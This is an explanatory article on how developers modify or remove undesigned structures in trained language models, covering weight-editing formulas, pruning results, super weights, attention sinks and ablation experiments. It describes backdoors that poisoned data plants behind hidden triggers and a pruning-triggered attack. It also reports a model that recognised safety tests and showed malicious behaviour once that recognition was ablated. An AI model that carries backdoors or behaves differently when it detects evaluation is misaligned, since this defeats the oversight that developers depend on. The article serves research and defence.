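# Whether Developers Can Safely Modify or Remove Structures They Did Not Design in Trained AI Systems

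## What are the undesigned structures in a trained model, and how can they be changed?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. People write its code, but training sets its weights (or parameters), which are billions of numbers that the code uses to make predictions. The code turns a passage into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them by tiny amounts over a vast body of text, each time in the direction that would have made the correct next token a little more probable.

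Developers design the architecture, which fixes the number of weights and how the code combines them. They also choose the data and the training objective (the score that training is meant to improve), but not what the weights come to compute. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* calls such systems "grown" for this reason. The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares them to steam engines, which worked for a long time before anyone understood how.

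A structure here means any part of a trained model that has an identifiable function, from a single weight to a whole layer. Most structures in a language model are undesigned, meaning that no developer specified them, but many are useful. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model predicts the next words better if it tracks what the writer feels, and training strengthens the weights that do this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives this explanation for the emotion-related patterns that the company's researchers found inside one of its models.

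A second stage, post-training, teaches the model to behave as an assistant. At this stage developers write down how the assistant should act, but they cannot cover every situation. Anthropic suggests that in situations they don't cover, the model may follow patterns of human behaviour retained from the first stage.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into scores for the possible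 next tokens.

A layer contains two blocks. The attention block is a set of attention heads working in parallel, and a head moves information between tokens: it computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one, mixes information from those tokens accordingly, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles one token at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write the whole update for layer ℓ as

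h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

where h is the residual stream, the two z's are the intermediate activations of the heads and neurons, and the two W's are the output matrices that turn those activations into additions to the stream. Each column of W_mlp is the fixed vector of one neuron.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a plain sum, so one can identify exactly what a given head contributed and subtract it. But whatever a layer adds stays in the stream, where later heads and neurons can use it, unless a later layer cancels it. The paper also reports hints that some heads and neurons mainly cancel what earlier layers added, by adding its negative. A developer who deleted one of these would leave the earlier layers' output in the stream, where later layers could use it.

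Much of what follows concerns directions, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher feeds it many texts about cats, averages each neuron's activation, and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is an axis of a three-dimensional space, these numbers give a point, and the arrow from zero to that point is the model's direction for cats.

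In practice, researchers usually take the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of texts. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, collected answers to 1,000 grade-school maths problems from models that reason in writing before they answer. They averaged the residual stream over the answers with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and subtracted the average over those with fewer than 100. The result is a direction for length of reasoning, which no developer had put there.

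### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A thousand-dimensional space can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. Interference is a small problem if each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were common, it kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rare, it stored more than two,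 at overlapping angles. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

Transformers are crowded enough to encourage it. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and every layer shares the same stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports an example from a real, though minimal, one-layer transformer. The researchers multiplied its matrices together to get "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of each token or concept on every other. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token makes "utions" more likely, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It likely arises because so many connections have to pass through a stream of only 256 dimensions.

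Some undesigned structure is noise that a developer might hope to remove. A connection's size is a poor guide to whether it should be removed, since helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Measuring each connection's effect on the output works better: removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's average prediction error by only 0.01 nats (the standard unit for this error). But the model has about 331 million virtual weights and only 2.9 million actual parameters. Each parameter contributes to many connections, so a developer cannot simply delete one, such as the connection from "IN" to "utions", from the original model.

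In October 2026, researchers openly disputed how common superposition is in large models. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts have a unifying theme that researchers had missed. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate overlapping concepts.

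Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not convinced. He worried, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that one can understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of having the complete picture. For anyone planning to delete the neuron, this matters more than the 90% figure. Cammarata acknowledges that neurons with one main function often have small related offshoots, which deletion would also remove.

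### Ways of changing a model

Six kinds of change recur in the research, and all start from a finished model. Gradient routing, by contrast, is used during training to control where new learning is stored in the model.

| Method | What it alters | Can developers undo it? | How precise is the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output of a chosen structure while the model runs: set to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input | Yes, by running the model normally | Down to one neuron, head or direction |
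| Steering | The residual stream, by adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs | Yes, by stopping | One direction, at chosen layers and strength |
| Weight editing | Chosen weights, by a calculated amount | Only with a saved copy or a record of the change | Chosen matrices, sometimes one direction within them |
| Pruning | Weights, neurons or layers, by deleting them | Only with a saved copy | Exact about the part, much less so about the function |
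| Fine-tuning | Potentially every weight, by further training on new examples | Only with a saved copy | Aims at behaviour; training picks the weight changes |
| Unlearning | Weights, by training or editing against chosen knowledge or abilities | Only with a saved copy | Aims at a topic or skill; the weights depend on the method |

Ablation began as a research tool. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) studied the role of single neurons as one way to understand an opaque network, an approach also used in neuroscience. Steering became widely known when Anthropic researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the company's model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. TIME reported that the effect lasted until the researchers reversed the boost.

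Sun and colleagues used both steering and weight editing on the same direction, so the two methods can be compared. For steering, they added a small multiple of the reasoning-length direction to the stream at every layer. Pushing toward shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models. Pushing toward longer reasoning on grade-school problems lengthened the reasoning as intended in a model with 8 billion parameters and in one with 1.5 billion, but it raised accuracy by about 10% in the larger model and lowered it by about 10% in the smaller one.

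To make the change permanent, the researchers looked for the attention heads that push the model toward short reasoning. They averaged what each head adds to the residual stream during short answers and measured how far that average points toward short reasoning. About 2% of heads stood out, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers then removed the short-reasoning component from those heads' output matrices, changing 0.1% of the model's parameters. Accuracy rose by 5.44% on short answers and by 2.43% across several maths benchmarks. A small edit can evidently do some good, but the share of parameters it changes is a weak measure of how much it affects the model, because all later components take their input from the same stream.

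Other weight edits alter factual associations. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) lists two such methods, ROME and MEMIT, which make targeted changes to MLP weights. Editing and unlearning overlap, since unlearning is a goal and editing is one way to achieve it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for instance, erases knowledge of a concept by finding a set of directions for it in each layer and removing them from the weights. It also subtracts concept directions from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

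*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested whether removing a concept's direction from a model's activations affects the concept more than removing a random direction does. For 472 pairings of a concept with a model, the researchers removed the concept's own direction and, separately, ten random directions, and measured how much each removal weakened the separation of the concept in the activations. Removing the concept's own direction weakened it at about 2,550 times the median rate for a random one, so the effect didn't come from removing just any direction. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to everything of interest. The comparison also doesn't show what else the model used the concept's direction for.

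### Removing a direction from the weights

The edit that Sun and colleagues made to their attention heads rests on a short formula, and the same formula recurs throughout this literature. Let r be the direction to remove, scaled to length one, and let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edited matrix is

W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and r rᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of any vector lying along r. The formula takes each column of W, finds how far it points along r, and subtracts exactly that much. (Papers that store vectors as rows put r on the right of W instead. The operation is the same.)

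Take a stream with two dimensions and an MLP block with two neurons. The first neuron writes the vector (2, 1) and the second writes (1, 3), so these are the columns of W. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

- The first neuron's vector has a component along r of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6).
- The second neuron's vector has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6).

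Both new vectors are at right angles to r. Whatever the two neurons' activations are, the block can no longer add anything along r.

The edit can't be undone from the edited matrix alone. The vectors (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) differ only along r, and the formula sends both to (0.8, −0.6), so no one could tell from the result which was there before. A developer who wants the old function back needs a saved copy of the original weights. The direction will still appear in the stream if another layer or the embeddings also write along r and haven't been edited.

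If a second, wanted concept lies along the first axis, s = (1, 0), its overlap with r is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A block that wrote s before the edit now writes (0.64, −0.48), so the signal along s shrinks by 36%. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the overlap, so a concept with an overlap of 0.1 loses only 1%, and one at right angles to r loses nothing. Under superposition, small overlaps like these would be everywhere.

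### What would make a change safe

A change counts as safe here only if it meets three conditions:

1. The target function is gone.
2. The model's other functions still work.
3. Both of these remain true on new inputs and after later training.

The first two conditions are easy to tell apart at the extremes. Setting every weight to zero removes the target function along with everything else, while leaving the model alone preserves every function, including the bad one. Real edits fall in between, and Kim and colleagues studied a case where the two conditions are in tension. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants through poisoned training examples and that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Their goal was for the edited model to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as the original would have responded to the same prompt without it, and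 to respond to ordinary prompts just as the original did.

In the tested models, a single direction captured most of the backdoor behaviour, so the projection formula was an obvious way to remove it. But that direction overlapped with the directions behind the model's refusal of harmful requests. Removing only the backdoor direction from a model with a planted sentiment backdoor made it give harmful answers more often. Protecting only the main refusal direction was not enough, because most of the overlap lay outside it. The NEEDLE method therefore protects four refusal directions.

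In the two-dimensional example, let r be the backdoor direction and s the refusal direction. NEEDLE protects s by making its correction only at right angles to s, and large enough to cancel the backdoor component. The first neuron's vector changes from (2, 1) to (2, −1.5). Its component along r is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its component along s is still 2. The change has length 2.5, compared with 2 under the plain formula, and falls entirely on the unprotected axis, so it does more harm to any other function that relies on that axis.

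Even then, preserving refusal in each matrix does not preserve it in the running model, because an edit to an early layer changes what later layers receive. Their output drifts even though their own weights still satisfy the equations. Kim and colleagues therefore work upward from layer 12 to layer 34, measuring the activations again after each layer and fitting a further correction for the drift. The full method had the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they compared, including 0% on attacks that inject malicious code, with minimal change in capability and safety. For the functions they measured, this is good evidence on the first two conditions.

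No such measurement can show that the third condition is met. NEEDLE starts from a known trigger and derives its directions from a sample of prompts. An undiscovered second trigger might work through a different direction, and there would be no reason to expect the edit to affect it. Later training can also restore the old function if it helps with the new examples, because the formula does not keep the component along r at zero once training resumes. Developers also cannot count on later training to remove whatever an edit missed, because backdoors persisted through safety training in earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite.

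## How much of a model can be removed, and which parts cannot?

Researchers have deleted large shares of the weights in many neural networks with little measured loss of performance. In several language models, however, setting one particular weight to zero ruins the output. Both are possible because most weights affect only a little of what a model computes, while a few affect almost everything computed after them.

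### Pruning

Pruning methods differ in how they choose what to delete. The simplest, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda ranks weights by their size multiplied by the size of their input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 adds 5 to the output, while a weight of 1 on an input of 0.5 adds only 0.5, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. SparseGPT deletes the weights whose removal changes a layer's output least, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Developers can also delete whole layers, usually those whose output differs least from their input.

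*On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, 2017) describes an early test that randomly deleted connections from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The intact network's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. With half the connections into any one of the top three convolutional layers deleted, that score stayed at or above 70.8%. Deleting over 70% of the connections into an upper layer reduced performance by less than 30%. The first layer was much more fragile, and deleting half its connections cut the score to 26.9%.

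The researchers damaged one layer at a time, so the result doesn't show that AlexNet could lose 70% of the connections in all its upper layers at once. Two dense layers near the top were the most robust. Removing 80% of the connections in either one reduced performance by less than 5%. AlexNet's developers had trained those layers with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, so the layers had already adapted to missing neurons.

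For language models, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights can be removed without retraining. Performance collapses past a sharp threshold. The effect of pruning also depends on the method. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), magnitude pruning consistently raised perplexity most, while Wanda and SparseGPT kept it close to the original in most models. Falcon 7B was an exception, with perplexity rising from 19.93 to 85.68 under Wanda.

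*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) gives more recent scores for pruned versions of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models carry an attack that pruning triggers, so their scores are only a rough guide to how an ordinary copy would perform after pruning.

| Pruning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of five tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
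| None | 71.9 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 84.1 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 66.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Wanda, 20% | 72.0 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 85.2 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 71.7 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 83.6 |
| Wanda, 50% | 55.2 | 62.6 | 36.6 | 64.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 58.0 | 65.2 | 35.4 | 69.7 |
| Wanda, two in every four | 33.3 | 47.3 | 2.4 | 27.5 |
| SparseGPT, two in every four | 38.9 | 53.8 | 5.5 | 32.0 |

Wanda and SparseGPT could remove a fifth of the weights with almost no loss on these tests, while magnitude pruning of the same share lowered the maths score by 18 points. At half the weights, Wanda lowered the general knowledge score by 8.5 points but nearly halved the coding score, a difference that is not visible in the average. The methods in the bottom two rows also remove half the weights, but they take exactly two from every group of four neighbours, a pattern that some chips can process faster. Under that restriction,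 the model can hardly code.

### Super weights

In Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one that the model cannot work without. It sits in the output matrix of an early MLP block. To find it, the researchers ran a single prompt through the model and looked for extreme values entering and leaving each of these matrices. Each output value is a sum of inputs times weights:

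y_j = Σ_k W_jk x_k

When input k and output j both spike, nearly all of y_j comes from the product W_jk x_k, and W_jk is the super weight. The researchers then deleted it and repeated the search until the spikes were mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and the most found in any model was six.

Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.11% to 35.14%. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on one set of texts and from 7.08 to 764 on another. Deleting 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.22% and raised perplexity only to 6.08 and 7.57. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

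In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models, using the published positions, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. But OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on a multiple-choice science test, down from 73.3%. A developer who ran only that test would have seen a moderate decline and missed that the model could barely predict text.

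The paper also argues that super weights are not universal, because deleting weights had no measurable effect in five other models. But in those models, the researchers deleted the largest weights instead of tracing spikes. Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights are usually harmless to delete, so the five models may still have super weights.

The weights a model cannot work without are not necessarily useful to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science test fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLP output matrices, accuracy rose from the same starting point to 64.18%.

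*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar concentration on a larger scale. Mixture-of-experts models replace an MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Pruning a very small number of these experts significantly reduces output quality.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the spikes that lead to super weights in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, comparing the sizes of all the numbers in the residual stream. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 of these numbers at each layer, and at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive ones always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues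 later listed for this model writes to dimension 2533.

To test whether these values matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model normally. They set the values to zero in one test and to their averages over 100 other texts in another.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
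| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The massive activations barely vary from text to text. The largest in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. They work as a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. Replacing them with their averages therefore changes almost nothing, but zeroing them removes values that later layers depend on.

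Normalisation explains why those layers need it. Before each block reads the stream, the model rescales each token's vector h to a standard length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. Two spikes of 2,557 and −1,507 give the vector a length of about 2,968. After rescaling they become about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that later blocks therefore receive almost identical vectors for tokens with spikes, whatever the words were. If a researcher sets the spikes to zero, the length drops and rescaling no longer shrinks the ordinary values. Later blocks then receive information about a particular word where they normally receive a nearly constant vector.

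The same paper traces how the spikes form. In an early MLP block, certain outputs grow with the square of the input's component along one direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks before this MLP block treat it the same way in every prompt and push it toward that direction. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produced spikes when placed first. A few late blocks cancel the spikes by adding their negative, which returns the stream to normal before the output.

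The spikes account for only part of a super weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight in Llama-7B but restored the spike it produces, the model recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy.

### Attention sinks

Researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to save memory on long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens. Perplexity surged when the first few tokens were dropped. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) brought it back down by keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked about as well, so the model depended on their positions much more than on the words there.

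The usual explanation for why the first token gets so much attention starts with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first one, which makes it a convenient place for surplus attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one 15-billion-parameter model, 46.7% of all attention went to the first token, and 83% in one layer.

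Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, and the massive activations help produce the sinks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one number in the first token's stream in LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the block that creates the massive activations. Lowering it from 8.81 to −7.5 or below prevented them and cut the first token's share of attention in the next block from 89% to about 46%. But a 46% share is still a strong sink, so the massive activations cannot be its only cause.

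Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that an attention sink works as an improvised gate. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token takes little from the rest of the text, so the sink reduces the head's effect. If this is right, a model with another way to reduce its heads' effects should have little need for sinks.

### Replacing the function by design

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried an early version of this. They trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, which the head could attend to instead of a real token. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. A model with an extra sink token at the start of its input still developed them.

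Some image models have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. In the largest such model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the massive activations had moved into one of the registers. Replacing all the registers' values with their averages left accuracy at 87.0%. The constant still formed even though the designers had provided a separate place for it.

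Gated attention goes further. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the current token's normalised stream, W is a learned matrix, σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. A gate near zero suppresses that part of the head's output. In the 15-billion-parameter model, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average over layers of the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761.

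The gates also helped when developers extended the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. The gated and ordinary versions scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on. After an extension to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated version scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's sinks adapt poorly to the change, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

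Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the idea more widely by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with a different change. The sink ratio they report measures how common sinks are.

| Change made before training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate that depends on the current stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
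| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Simple squashing function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions with long contexts (positions 1,024 to 5,120) | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The gate prevented most sinks only when it could respond to the text, which supports the view that sinks had been doing this job. Spikes and sinks can also occur separately, as the table shows. Changing the normalisation shrank the spikes and left the sinks, while long-context training shrank the sinks and left the spikes. Perplexity barely changed in any of these models, even though zeroing the spikes in a finished model severely damages it. A trained model may therefore depend on a function that another model of the same size never needs.

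Later work has mostly confirmed the effect of gating. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found weaker sinks and smaller massive activations in a gated 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and much smaller massive activations in a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. During training, every later token that attends to the sink sends a learning signal back to it, and these signals add up. The paper suggests that the gate prevents massive activations by weakening each signal, even if the attention stays the same.

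In the main dissenting paper, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) found that gating did not reproduce the published effect. Their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence against results at 7 and 15 billion. They make a stronger point about current products. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses the gate in some of its layers and is advertised as having a million-token context, but they know of no published sink measurements at that length.

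All these replacements were made before training. They help developers of future models, but a finished model without gates still relies on its sinks. Deleting those sinks would cause the damage seen in the memory-saving experiments.

### Ablating the concepts used in reasoning

A constant or a gate can take over from massive activations and sinks because these carry little information about the particular text. A 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ablated an undesigned structure that carries a great deal. The researchers found it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Adding the direction for "spider" to the stream makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The calculation starts from the matrix

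J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

which measures how a tiny change in the stream at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged this over 1,000 prompts and multiplied the result by the matrix that converts the stream into token scores.

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream. The paper calls this part of the stream the J-space. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction is active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

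For the broader ablation, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a chosen range of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the test would target reasoning more than output. The removed directions varied by token. Projecting out a fixed set of directions could not delete the J-space, because there are more J-lens directions than dimensions and together they may cover the whole stream.

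When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell from near perfect to almost zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. In tests on 14 tasks, the model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, extract answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on others, including analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps holding what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

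Other J-lens ablations changed the model's behaviour. When part of the J-space was removed, Sonnet 4.5's descriptions of its own processing became more mechanical, while control changes of equal size had little effect. In safety tests, some active directions, such as "fake" and "fictional", were signs that the model had recognised the test. Ablating them could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not shown before.

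The evidence from other models is mixed. Neel Nanda's commentary on the paper includes an independent replication of some of its findings on an open-weight model. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did worse than an older method at every layer of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. This casts doubt on how well the lens reads small, old models, but it doesn't test the ablation.

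*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a narrower ablation on three open models. Removing the direction for the concept a question was about left the answer unchanged in 72% of cases for Qwen, 71% for Ouro and 61% for Huginn. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed the answer. Ouro runs the stream through the same layers several times. Removing the concept's direction only on the second pass changed no answers, because later passes rebuilt the concept.

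## Does removing a part reveal what it does?

Researchers often infer what a part of a model does by ablating it and seeing what goes wrong, but each of the following steps in this reasoning has failed in experiments. If the model can no longer translate, they infer that the part helped with translation. If nothing goes wrong, they infer that the model does not need the part. Developers can then use these inferences to choose what to delete or where to edit.

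### Neuron deletion

At DeepMind in 2018, Morcos and Barrett used deletion to find out whether the neurons that people can interpret are also the ones a network relies on. A typical interpretable neuron is a "cat neuron", which is active only for pictures of cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, describe the full experiments on three image classifiers. They set units to zero one at a time. A unit was a single neuron in the smallest network. In the other two it was a feature map, which is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. They scored how interpretable each unit was by its selectivity:

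selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on all other classes scores 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor indicator of its importance. In the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no rank correlation (0.095) with the harm from deleting a unit. In the second network the correlation was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less harm, although the early layers produced most of that effect. In the largest network, deleting selective units was no more harmful than deleting others.

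Later work qualified this result. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed it for single units, but selectivity looked mildly useful when they deleted many units together.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews an experiment that ablated each of the 48 attention heads in a translation model. Ablation reduced translation quality substantially for 17 heads, moderately for 13 and minimally for 18. Some of the dispensable heads had clear patterns and some of the critical ones had obscure patterns, so a developer who can say what a part responds to still does not know how much the model depends on it.

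### Self-repair

Ablating a part may not show how much the model depends on it, because the rest of the model may respond to the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the token the model predicts. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer, here by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

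Later layers made up for part of the drop in the leading token's score. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the score. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout could not explain this, because DeepMind had trained the model without it.

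Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary training text. They define it as

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head removes this direct effect, a change of −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from negligible to more than the head's own effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

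Part of the compensation comes from the normalisation that the model applies just before computing scores. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so rescaling it increases the effect of the remaining components on the scores. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

Another part comes from neurons that counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons do this on different texts, so a developer can't find them all from a few prompts.

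Neither mechanism involves a spare part that takes over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by a graded dose, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later part r to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

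E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

For example, a part with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, so it counts against the right verdict. Without the signal, it contributes +0.5. The part follows the same rule in both cases, though someone who compared only these two points might conclude that a backup had switched on.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted results at doses the researchers had left out of the fit, typically to within 9% of a part's range. This evidence is too narrow to settle what happens in general. It comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and from parts selected because their weights favour or suppress words about truth.

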